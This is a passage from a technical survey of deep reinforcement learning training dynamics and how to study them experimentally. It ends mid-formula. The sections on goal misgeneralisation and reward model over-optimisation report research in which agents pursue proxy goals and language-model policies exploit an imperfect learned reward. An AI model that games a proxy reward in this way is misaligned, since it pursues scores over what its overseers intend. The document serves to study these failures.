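Two policies can earn the same reward throughout training and still behave differently afterwards. During training, the corridor's exit is always to the right of D, so "move right" and "move to the exit" give identical results. If someone later moves the exit to the left of A, only a robot that follows the second policy will find it. Since both policies earn the same training reward, which one the robot learns depends on the biases of the learning algorithm and the network.

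### Why TD learning discourages generalisation

A network trained on fixed labels usually learns the broad shape of a function first and the fine detail later. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) showed that TD learning tends to reverse this order. The paper calls a value function smooth if each state's value is close to the expected value of the next state.

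Suppose two states always lead to each other, their true values are 51 and 49, and both estimates start at zero. The smooth part of the value function is the average, 50, and the rest is the difference between the two values. With a discount of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, ten sweeps of TD updates remove 89% of the error in the difference but only 1% of the error in the average, leaving estimates of 1.39 and −0.39.

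The average is slow to learn because a shared error almost cancels out of the TD error. If both estimates are too low by 1, each target is too low by 0.99, which leaves a TD error of only 0.01. If one estimate is too low by 1 and the other too high by 1, the TD errors have a size of 1.99. In general, one can split the error in a table into eigenvectors of the matrix of transition probabilities. With small steps, the component with eigenvalue $\mu_i$ shrinks in proportion to

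$$e^{-t(1-\gamma\mu_i)}.$$

The eigenvalue is 1 for a constant function and −1 for one that changes sign at every step. Training on actual returns shrinks every component at the same rate, $e^{-t}$.

A network generalises by giving similar inputs similar outputs, which suits the smooth part of the value function. But that part appears late in TD learning, and until then the network has to fit sharp differences between neighbouring states. Lyle and colleagues argue that this trains the network to treat states separately, so an update at one state changes its value estimates for other states less. The argument holds only if neighbouring states look alike, and for networks it also relies on an approximation for small update steps.

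To test it, they took one optimisation step on each of a set of transitions, always from the same starting weights, and recorded how the values of all the sampled states changed. The update rank is the approximate rank of the resulting matrix. A table has the highest possible update rank because each step changes only one value, while a network with a single weight has an update rank of one. In Atari games with frequent rewards, DQN networks had a higher update rank after five million frames than at initialisation, so they generalised less between states than an untrained network. Without rewards, the update rank stayed low.

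The pattern also appeared in ProcGen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. Critics that shared no weights with the actor had the highest update rank early in training and actors had the lowest, though some actors later overtook the critics. Weak generalisation also limits how far an update can feed back into its own target, so it may make TD learning more stable but less able to cope with new situations.

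If the damage comes from early targets, a fresh network trained only on the finished agent's outputs should avoid it. On Atari, these copies were less sensitive to image noise than the original agent, and networks trained to copy its actions matched or nearly matched its score in three of four games. On ProcGen, Lyle and colleagues trained PPO agents on ten levels of each game and tested the copies on new levels. The copies did significantly better than the originals in five games, including *BigFish* and *BossFight*. This is good evidence that the training history harms generalisation, but copying removes moving targets as well as TD updates, so plasticity loss could also explain the improvement.

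### Regret and complexity

Training often settles for a while on a simple policy that isn't the best one. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) uses singular learning theory to study why. Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour.

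They replace gradient descent with an idealised learner that keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights $w$. After $n$ trajectories (complete episodes), the distribution is

$$p(w\mid D_n) \propto e^{-nG_n(w)}\,\varphi(w),$$

where $\varphi$ is the distribution before any data and $G_n(w)$ is the estimated regret, meaning the best achievable expected return minus that of the policy with weights $w$. Other policies may have collected the trajectories, so the estimate weights each one by a ratio of probabilities, as the correction for mismatched sampling and training software does with tokens. The environment's own probabilities cancel from this ratio, so the learner needn't know them.

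The learner favours a region of weights for its low regret and for its volume, since a region with many nearly equivalent weights has more total probability. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how fast this volume shrinks as the allowed regret approaches the minimum. If the extra regret is $w^2$ for a single weight $w$, the weights with regret within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum occupy a length proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, and the LLC is 1/2. If it is $w^4$, the length is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. Making $\varepsilon$ 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first region a hundredfold and the second only tenfold. A solution with a low LLC is therefore simple, in the sense that its weights don't need to be set precisely.

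With $n$ trajectories, the learner tolerates extra regret of about $1/n$. The volume of a region with coefficient $\lambda$ is then roughly $n^{-\lambda}$, and the negative logarithm of its total weight, called the free energy, is

$$F_n \approx n\,G_n(w_0) + \lambda \log n,$$

where $w_0$ is the best point in the region. The learner prefers the region with the lower free energy. Regret counts in proportion to $n$ and complexity only in proportion to $\log n$, so a simple policy can win at first and lose later. The change comes at a critical sample size $n^*$, given by

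$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\text{difference in LLC}}{\text{difference in regret}}.$$

Suppose the simple policy has an LLC of 28.4, the complex one has an LLC of 126.2, and the regret gap is 0.05. The difference in LLC divided by the regret gap is about 1,955, which gives $n^* \approx 19{,}300$ trajectories. The LLCs are averages that Elliott and colleagues measured, but the regret gap is assumed for illustration. Halving the gap would raise $n^*$ to about 41,600.

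The calculation also shows why $n^*$ can't be used to forecast training time. If every reward were ten times as large, the regret gap would be 0.5 and $n^*$ would fall to about 1,420. In plain gradient descent, the same change would only act like a tenfold increase in the learning rate. The theory's predictions about the order in which policies should appear are therefore more convincing than its predictions about when they should appear.

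### Opposing staircases in a small grid

Elliott and colleagues tested that order on a 13 by 13 grid with walls around the edge. A mouse and a piece of cheese start in two of the 121 open cells, and the mouse earns a reward only by reaching the cheese. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. A convolutional network learned the task with plain REINFORCE, without a critic. There are only 14,520 possible states, so the researchers could compute each policy's regret exactly.

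The table describes 25 models trained with a discount of 0.98 and with the cheese placed at random in 60% of episodes. Elliott and colleagues chose these settings because they most often produced all three phases.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it lies on a shortest path | 126.2 | 47.0 |
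| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

Regret stayed nearly level within each phase and fell quickly between phases, when the LLC rose just as quickly. In phase 3 the LLC then drifted down although the behaviour hardly changed, so training apparently kept finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. The LLC estimates come from sampling weights near the trained ones and depend on the sampler's settings, so the differences between phases are more trustworthy than the exact values.

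The timing of the transitions fits the theory less well. Over runs with different settings, the number of gradient steps needed to move from phase 1 to phase 2 closely followed

$$-180 + 688\,\alpha + \frac{15.1}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese. A lower discount makes the detours of phase 1 more costly, and it did bring the transition forward. Elliott and colleagues expected a higher $\alpha$ to increase the incentive to leave phase 1 as well. But raising $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.7 delayed the move to phase 2 by about 200 steps. With high values of both $\alpha$ and the discount, some agents skipped phase 2 altogether.

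The theorem behind the free energy formula requires that no possible trajectory has a higher return than the best expected return from its starting state. Deterministic environments satisfy this if the network can represent an optimal policy, but random rewards can violate it. For example, if the best action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, the best expected return is 0.5, but some episodes return 1. Solutions that are only locally optimal need a further condition, which has to be checked separately. This matters here because the mouse's first two phases are suboptimal, and the formula for $n^*$ compares such solutions.

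Nobody has proved that gradient descent behaves like the idealised learner. Gradient descent starts at one point and moves locally, whereas the idealised learner compares all regions at once. In the grid experiment, which used one small, deterministic task, the phases came in the same order for both.

### Competing explanations for plateaus

Ray interference, the competition between skills that share weights, could produce the same phases. A general preference for moving up and left takes the mouse towards cheese in the corner, but away from cheese below it or to its right. A mouse with that preference rarely reaches cheese below it, so it gets few rewards from which to learn the other skill. The rise in LLC is consistent with both explanations, because learning a second skill would probably make the network more complex either way.

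Training the same network on the correct moves for every state could separate ray interference from simplicity as explanations for the plateaus. Ray interference disappears with such labels, so if it causes the plateaus, they should disappear too. If they remained, simplicity would be the better explanation. Their disappearance would be less decisive, because the labels also change the loss and hence its geometry.

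Another test would start from a policy that already goes straight to the cheese, then sample from the idealised learner's distribution with $n$ well below $n^*$. The simplicity account predicts that the policy will drift back toward seeking the corner. Ray interference gives no reason to expect the agent to lose a skill it has already learned.

A plateau can also arise without competing skills or a simpler rival strategy. In *The RL Perceptron*, Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023) derived exact learning equations for a single-layer network with very many inputs. In each episode the network makes $T$ left-or-right choices, and a second, fixed network determines which are correct. In the basic version, the learner earns a reward only if all $T$ choices are correct.

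Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the two networks' weights. Each choice is then correct with probability

$$P = 1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}.$$

At the start $\rho$ is about 0 and $P$ is one half, so with 12 choices only one episode in 4,096 earns a reward. The rate at which the learner's weights align with the correct ones contains the factor $P^{T-1}$, which is initially 1/2,048 and rises to 0.18 by the time $\rho$ reaches 0.9. Learning therefore begins with a long plateau and then speeds up sharply, and more choices per episode make the plateau longer. The same network has no plateau when it learns from labels.

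All the choices follow one rule, so learning one skill does not slow the learning of another. Scarce reward is enough to produce the shape of the learning curve, so it is risky to infer ray interference, or a change in complexity, from that shape alone.

The model also shows how the reward rule affects the final policy. If getting most of the 13 choices right is enough for a reward, the policy improves faster at first but ends up less accurate, because the reward also reinforces the wrong choices in a successful episode. A penalty for failure also shortens the initial plateau, but too large a penalty creates a second stable solution with poor accuracy, and training usually ends there.

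Patel and colleagues found the same trade-off between speed and accuracy in a modified *BossFight*, where agents had to survive by dodging projectiles. Agents trained with one life learned more slowly than those trained with four, but eventually did better when both were tested with one. However, the exact equations leave out much of reinforcement learning, because in the setting they describe, the network's actions never affect its next input.

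### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In phase 2 of the grid experiment, the mouse moves efficiently toward the wrong place. Such behaviour is called goal misgeneralisation when it appears after training, in situations that differ from the training ones. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which an agent in a new situation gets stuck or acts at random.

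In one task, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of randomly generated mazes. After the cheese was moved, the mouse could still find its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it kept going to that corner. In *CoinRun*, an agent learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

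The rewards in these tasks were correct, but training never distinguished the intended goal from an easier substitute. The same confusion can arise with colour and shape as with location. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

In *CoinRun*, the actor and the critic learned different substitutes for the intended goal, so the actor was not simply following a mistaken critic. The critic gave high values to states near the final wall, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference to those values. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Correcting the critic might therefore leave the actor's behaviour unchanged.

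Moving the goal in some training levels helps, but Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of levels have the cheese away from the corner. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training only gets within 0.01 of the best possible average return, it can stop at this policy.

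They trained PPO agents on three small maze tasks and varied the share of levels in which the substitute goal gave the wrong behaviour. The table also includes Langosco and colleagues' result for *CoinRun*.

| Task | Substitute goal | Share of such levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Keys and chests (only opening chests earns reward) | Collect keys | About 10% |
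| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| *CoinRun* | Run to the right-hand end | 2% greatly reduced the problem |

The free energy formula offers one reason why rare exceptions have so little effect. If they make up a share $\alpha$ of the levels, the regret gap between the corner policy and the cheese policy is proportional to $\alpha$. Cutting $\alpha$ tenfold then raises the critical sample size more than tenfold. If this explanation is right, longer training should eventually fix the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer training made agents only slightly more robust on the dish task.

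Their own remedy is to choose training levels by regret. A level in which the mouse runs to an empty corner has high regret, so the method keeps selecting it. In the corner task, every version of this method worked when only 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The strongest version also edited levels to make similar ones and was given the best possible return for each level. It was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

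Without that knowledge, the method has to estimate the best possible return, for instance from the best result so far on the same level. This failed in the keys-and-chests task, where one version did worse than ordinary training. An agent that has never done well on a level appears to have little regret there, so the method neglects the levels the agent most needs. The method also depends on correct rewards in unusual levels, which a designer is least likely to have considered.

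Goal misgeneralisation probably doesn't require deep learning and reinforcement learning together. Supervised networks also learn shortcuts, such as recognising an animal by its usual background. Reinforcement learning adds a policy that can act on the shortcut for many steps and end up far from the intended goal.

### Optimising a learned reward too far

For language models, the reward itself is often a network's estimate. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the policy to score well with that model. The reward model is quick and easy to use but imperfect, and continued training against it eventually makes the answers worse.

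Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without collecting large numbers of human judgements. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels, and then optimised a language model against each of these. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

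They expressed the gold reward in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the one it started from. For PPO, the relation was

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its data. The peak comes at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold reward reaches its maximum of 1.79 at a divergence of about 20, and by a divergence of 148 the whole gain has gone. The formula can't hold very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

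Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. They chose the formula $R(d) = d(a - bd)$ using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Best-of-$n$ changes no weights, so over-optimisation can't come only from reinforcement learning or training dynamics.

Part of the effect comes from selecting answers that happen to be scored too high, just as the maximum in Q-learning selects overestimated values. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average only half of any gain in score is real. As Gao and colleagues point out, this slows the rise in true reward but never makes it fall. The true reward can fall if, for example, the reward model's errors are larger for unusual answers. The model may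 have learned that longer answers are usually better, which may be right for most of the answers in its data but wrong for the very long ones that a policy learns to write. The reward model is frozen, so nothing corrects its mistakes, just as nothing corrected the passive agent's mistakes in the tandem experiment.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. Penalising divergence from the starting policy had the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn this may depend on their settings.

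Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and similar methods. The PPO formula also fitted these methods well, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the gain in true reward is at most

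$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

If $p$ is 0.001, then 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most $3.26\sigma$, and a divergence above 5.3 can't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise it to $3.90\sigma$, which is only 20% higher. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the prediction explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

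The bound gives the point at which further optimisation stops being useful, but it doesn't explain why the true reward falls afterwards. It also assumes that a comparison gives no information about similar answers, whereas a neural reward model generalises from one answer to another. The experiments used best-of-$n$ and a direct reweighting of the policy's answers, so they don't establish that the same law holds for PPO.

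## How to study training dynamics in deep reinforcement learning

Many disagreements about deep RL's failures persist because the experiments changed several things at once. Switching from DQN to training on labelled images, or to PPO, always changes several things. To attribute a behaviour to the combination of deep learning and reinforcement learning, researchers have to vary the components separately, then check whether their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects.

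### Crossing the data with the targets

The basic design has four cells, each with a familiar method.

| | Fixed targets | Bootstrapped targets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | Supervised regression | Offline Q-learning |
| Self-generated data | Policy gradient on sampled returns | Online Q-learning |

A fixed target here is one that contains no estimate from the network being trained. Sampled returns count as fixed, although they drift as the policy that generates them changes.

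These methods differ in other ways too. For example, a policy gradient trains action probabilities instead of values. A critic that learns from sampled returns, while the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, is a closer match. All four cells can then use the same network, squared error and optimiser. One mismatch remains in the top row, because recorded returns reflect the policies that collected the data, whereas offline Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy. Evaluating one fixed policy in both cells of that row removes this mismatch, but it also removes the maximum over actions and the upward bias it causes.

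Researchers then repeat all four cells, once with linear features and once with a deep network. Suppose they measure the average error of the value estimates against sampled returns after the same number of updates in every cell. The numbers below are invented.

| Method | Linear features | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised regression | 10 | 4 |
| Offline Q-learning | 14 | 12 |
| Sampled returns, self-generated data | 12 | 7 |
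| Online Q-learning | 17 | 35 |

Let $Y_{db}$ be the error, with $d=1$ for self-generated data and $b=1$ for bootstrapped targets. The interaction is a difference of differences:

$$I = (Y_{11}-Y_{10}) - (Y_{01}-Y_{00}).$$

With linear features, bootstrapping adds 5 to the error on self-generated data and 4 on fixed data, so $I = 1$. With a deep network, it adds 28 and 8, so $I = 20$. Using a deep network therefore increases the interaction by 19. The deep column alone would show that bootstrapping and self-generated data make each other worse, but not that this requires a deep network.

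Whether there is an interaction can depend on whether errors are compared as differences or as ratios. Bootstrapping multiplies the deep network's error by 5 on self-generated data and by 3 on fixed data. If the error of 35 were 21 instead, both ratios would be 3, and there would be an interaction of 6 in differences but none in ratios. Ratios suit errors that grow exponentially, and researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

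An interaction is also harder to measure than a difference between two cells, because every cell adds noise to the estimate. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 6 and each cell has five runs, a 95% interval for the increase of 19 extends from about 4 to 34. Matching the precision of a two-cell comparison would take four times as many runs per cell.

*Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) uses a two-by-two design. The encoder (the convolutional layers that process the screen) either trained normally or stayed frozen at its random initial weights. The screens were either unaltered or centred by subtracting the game's average screen from each one. Each of six networks started from the same weights in all four settings, which removes differences in initial weights as a source of noise when comparing settings.

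In *Pong*, centring raised the number of live units in the layer after a frozen encoder from 3–6 to 59–63 out of 64. With a trained encoder, at least 63 were alive without centring. The interaction is more than 50 units, but it is partly a ceiling effect, since the trained networks had almost no room to improve. Scores can have a similar floor effect, because an agent that already plays at random can't get much worse.

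### What freezing each part isolates

Training on a fixed dataset removes the agent's control over its experience, but it also prevents the agent from correcting overestimated actions by trying them. The result depends on the dataset. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, trained DQN on recorded Atari play. The agent never got past simple behaviour on *Ice Hockey*, where the recorded player was weak, but it learned to play *Ms. Pac-Man* well before its performance collapsed.

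*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that rankings of algorithms transferred poorly between data from different kinds of expert, such as planners and RL agents. The rankings agreed less across kinds of expert than across random groups of datasets of the same size. A study should therefore repeat its fixed-data cells on several recordings. The order of the data within a recording also matters, because shuffling it removes the drift.

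Freezing the targets stops both their movement and the feedback from the network's errors. Training on another agent's targets, as in one version of the tandem experiment, removes the feedback but keeps the movement. Frozen targets from a half-trained agent are wrong, so the experiment should measure how well the network fits them.

Freezing the policy that collects the data fixes both the data distribution and the values of that policy, but bootstrapped targets still change until the value estimates settle. Gulcehre and colleagues repeated the forked tandem experiment and also tracked effective rank. Performance fell both under Q-learning and when sampled returns were the targets, but effective rank stayed level in the first case and rose in the second, so it did not predict the decline. Performance fell less with sampled returns in most games, so bootstrapping seems to account for part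 of the damage.

### What to log during training

Scores alone don't distinguish one kind of failure from another, so researchers also measure what happens inside the network. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes such measures on a separate buffer of observations and calls them "correlative indicators". Using the same observations for every agent is sensible because an agent could otherwise have more varied features simply because it visits more varied screens.

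To measure value error, researchers need a reference on the same scale as the estimates. An agent that earns a reward of 1 on each of 1,000 steps has a score of 1,000, but its return with a discount of 0.99 is about 100, so an accurate critic would seem to underestimate badly if compared with the score. The Atari experiments on inflated values showed that the size of the error alone is a weak predictor of how well an agent plays, so researchers should separately log the error in the estimated differences in value between actions.

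#### Effective rank

Effective rank has had the most thorough test. Gulcehre and colleagues found that higher effective rank went with higher scores among agents trained with one algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates. The relationship disappeared when they included more models and a wider range of settings. In one set of experiments on two games, the relationship was strong for networks with ReLU units and mostly absent for networks with tanh units.

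Low rank can have different causes. At low learning rates, rank was low because the agent had learned only simple behaviour, and at high learning rates because many units had died. Rank also collapsed within a few updates at the start of training, without harming the agent.

Raising the rank did not reliably help either. Gulcehre and colleagues added an auxiliary loss that trains the network to produce similar features for an image and a distorted copy of it. With a large weight on this loss, rank stayed high but scores fell. Networks trained by supervised learning to imitate the recorded actions also kept a much higher rank than DQN on the same data, yet scored lower.

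Rank may still help in choosing between similar runs, but whether it is a better guide than the number of dead units can depend on the stage of training. Gulcehre and colleagues used each measure to pick one of 12 learning rates and calculated the regret of the choice, where lower is better. After 2 million updates, picking the highest rank gave a mean regret of 0.24, compared with 0.45 for picking the fewest dead units. After 20 million updates, the regret was 0.40 for rank and 0.25 for dead units.

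Published ranks are not always comparable. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) counts the directions needed to reach 99% of the sum of squared singular values, while Gulcehre and colleagues use the sum of the unsquared values. For a layer with one singular value of 30 and nine of 1, the rank is 1 with squaring and 10 without it.

Evidence from 2026 is just as mixed. In *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), a study of supervised networks that learn a series of tasks, effective rank put the methods in the right order on one image benchmark. On another, it no longer agreed with the spectral norm, a measure that earlier work had linked to plasticity. In *PRIME* (2026), which trains teams of drones to provide emergency communications, the agent with the highest rank had about 40% dormant units, and its policy was no better.

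#### Dormant and dead units

*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reported a rise in dormant units in DQN. Norton's experiments give a reason to be cautious about reading this rise as a sign of trouble. Norton had earlier concluded that the number of live units measures how complex a game is, but withdraws that conclusion in the new study.

The number depends on how far a layer's inputs lie from zero. Norton measures this by the offset, which for pixel values with means $m_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$ is

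$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i m_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}.$$

The offset is 25 for *Pong*, which has a bright background that hardly changes, and 1.6 for *Space Invaders*, which has a dark background with a lot of movement. A random encoder passes the offset on roughly unchanged. When the offset is large, a typical ReLU unit in the next layer is either on for every screen or dead. A difference in dead units between two games may therefore reflect little more than the brightness of their screens.

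Reviving units helped in *Pong* but made no clear difference in *Breakout*. On centred *Pong* screens, every agent with a frozen encoder reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, but none did within 50 million on unaltered screens. In *Breakout*, centring raised the number of live units from 9–26 to 30–37, but average scores changed by less than they varied between repeated runs. Lowering one layer's learning rate kept even more units alive and reduced the scores, though slower learning could explain the drop.

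In Norton's earlier study, *Pong* agents with only 3 to 8 live units still reached expert level, though after much longer training. These are small networks, and most comparisons use one run per encoder and setting, but one clear exception is enough to show that the number of live units does not measure skill.

#### Gradients instead of activations

In *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should measure a unit's gradient, which reflects whether it can still change, rather than its activation, which reflects what it contributes now. In networks with residual connections, several branches add together before the activation, so the sum doesn't show what each branch contributed. Normalisation also rescales the outputs, and some types of unit can still learn when their output is near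 zero.

Their measure, GraMa, replaces the activation in the dormancy score with the size of the gradient:

$$G_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|\nabla_{h_i}L(x)|}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \mathbb{E}_x\,|\nabla_{h_k}L(x)|},$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's output and $N$ is the number of units in the layer. A unit with a score below a small threshold counts as inactive.

Liu and colleagues claim that in plain ReLU networks, GraMa also finds every unit with zero activation, because such a unit has a zero gradient. This is true of the gradient with respect to the unit's input, but GraMa's formula uses the gradient with respect to the unit's output, which depends on later layers and can be large even when the unit is dead. Anyone who reuses the measure should check which gradient the code records.

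The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. On four hard control tasks, with four runs per task, resetting units with low gradients in BRO's residual network gave higher scores than resetting units with low activations. In a plain ReLU network on a supervised task, both kinds of reset worked about equally well. Liu and colleagues also removed the units that GraMa flagged and found that performance barely fell. This shows that the units contributed little at the time, but not that they had lost the ability to learn.

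With tanh units, resets guided by GraMa gave better scores than activation-based resets, yet the share of inactive units kept rising. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026), a study of agents that learn in teams, identifies another group of units by their low update activity. Resets designed for dormant or low-gradient units did not fix these units, and their number followed a different trend from the other two counts.

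#### Other measures

Gradient and weight norms are easy to record but ambiguous. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that large dense networks that failed had more dormant units in their critics and collapsing gradients late in training. Resets helped those networks but not large sparse ones, which had kept their ability to learn. Weight norms can also mislead when training uses weight decay. *Load Balancing Neurons* points out that a dormant unit receives no gradient to oppose the decay, so its weights shrink.

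| Measure | Evidence of a link with performance | Case where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Predicted PPO's performance in mazes better than dead units did | Falls as units go dormant under weight decay |
| Gradient norm | Collapsed in large dense networks that failed | A language model with too much supervised training had larger gradients and improved less |
| Churn | Penalising it raised PPO's scores on several robot tasks | Some churn helps agents explore |
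| Policy entropy | Tracked performance during language-model training | Looked normal in PPO policies that had collapsed |
| LLC | Rose when regret fell in a small grid | Later drifted down while behaviour hardly changed |

Subtracting a policy's average entropy within a state from the entropy of its actions pooled over all states solves the entropy problem, because the difference measures how much the policy responds to its state. Suppose a healthy policy always goes left in half the states and always goes right in the others, while a collapsed policy picks at random everywhere. Both go left half the time overall, so both have a pooled entropy of 0.69 nats. The average entropy within a state is 0 for the healthy policy and 0.69 for the collapsed one, so the difference is 0.69 for the healthy policy and 0 for the collapsed one.

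For the LLC, the evidence comes from one small task, and nobody has shown that it predicts how an agent will do later.

### Random seeds and intervals

Runs of the same algorithm can differ a lot when only the random seed changes. The seed determines the initial weights, the random actions and the order of the samples. Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that the averages of two groups of five runs, all from one algorithm with identical settings, could look like the results of two different algorithms.

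Deep RL studies still normally use only a few random seeds. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) describes three seeds as commonplace in papers at the major conferences. Limited compute is a large part of the reason. With three seeds, that study's Atari experiments took 81 runs and about 1,600 GPU-hours, so ten seeds would have taken more than 5,000 GPU-hours.

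Three runs give very little information about a single task. All three fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time, and then even the full range from worst to best misses it. With six runs, this happens about 3% of the time.

In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues proposed reporting confidence intervals that combine runs from many tasks. Their stratified bootstrap resamples the runs within each task with replacement and recomputes the interquartile mean. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This works well with a few runs on each of many tasks, but the interval covers only variation between runs. A different choice of tasks or settings could change the result by much more.

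The interquartile mean is also a poor summary for a study of collapse. It drops the lowest quarter of the scores, so if one run in five collapses, it can leave out every failure. Such a study should report how many runs collapsed and when.

Repeated runs also show whether a planned comparison is possible. Norton decided in advance to treat two *Pong* agents as equally fast if one took at most 1.5 times as long as the other. But repeated runs of the same agent, with the same encoder and settings, differed by a factor of up to 1.8.

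### Settings that do not transfer

A comparison of algorithms can easily end up measuring how well each was tuned. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) recounts that SimPLe, a method that learns a model of the game, appeared to beat Rainbow after 100,000 steps of experience. Van Hasselt and colleagues then tuned Rainbow for this short training and found it significantly stronger. Castro also cites a broad study by Ceron and colleagues in which the effect of hyperparameters, and the resulting ranking of algorithms, varied widely from game to game.

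Using one learning rate for every cell of a factorial design can create an interaction or hide one. Gulcehre and colleagues found that both DQN and supervised imitation lost rank when the learning rate was high enough, but DQN did so at lower rates. If researchers tested only a rate between the two thresholds, rank loss would seem to result from TD learning alone, whereas at a higher rate it would seem to be a general property of neural networks. They can avoid this by trying the same range of learning rates in every cell and reporting the results at each rate.

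### Whether benchmark results carry over

Castro argues that RL research should put less effort into showing what agents can achieve and more into understanding how they learn. He also wants researchers to state exactly how a benchmark corresponds to the mathematical problem their algorithm is meant to solve. His example is the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard collection of Atari games.

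Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes that the agent sees the full state of a Markov decision process, and that this state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Atari agents normally see four stacked images, and each action repeats for four frames. Castro changed these two numbers for DQN on five games and found large effects on performance. He concludes that the images are only partial observations of the state. Most agents also train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so they can't distinguish an event worth 1 point from one worth 1,000.

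Some of these choices affect the training dynamics directly. Two popular libraries end an episode when the player loses a life, and two others don't by default. Ending the episode there removes the bootstrapped term from that step's target. Two laboratories could therefore both describe their algorithm as DQN, train it on the same game, and measure different amounts of value inflation.

Rankings can also depend on which games a study includes. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of the Atari games, with five runs per game, and the ranking changed dramatically between subsets. He recommends tuning on one set of games and testing on another, reporting the discount factors used in training and evaluation, justifying the length of training, and analysing games individually.

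*Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) examines the length of training. Many studies give agents 100,000 steps of experience, while the older standard is 200 million frames, or 500 times as much. Korkmaz argues that researchers wrongly assumed that the algorithms that perform best at the longer length would also perform best at the shorter one.

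The theoretical part concerns linear features. Over $K$ episodes, and leaving out constants, the total regret in the worst case grows as

$$d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\,\mathcal{I}\,K,$$

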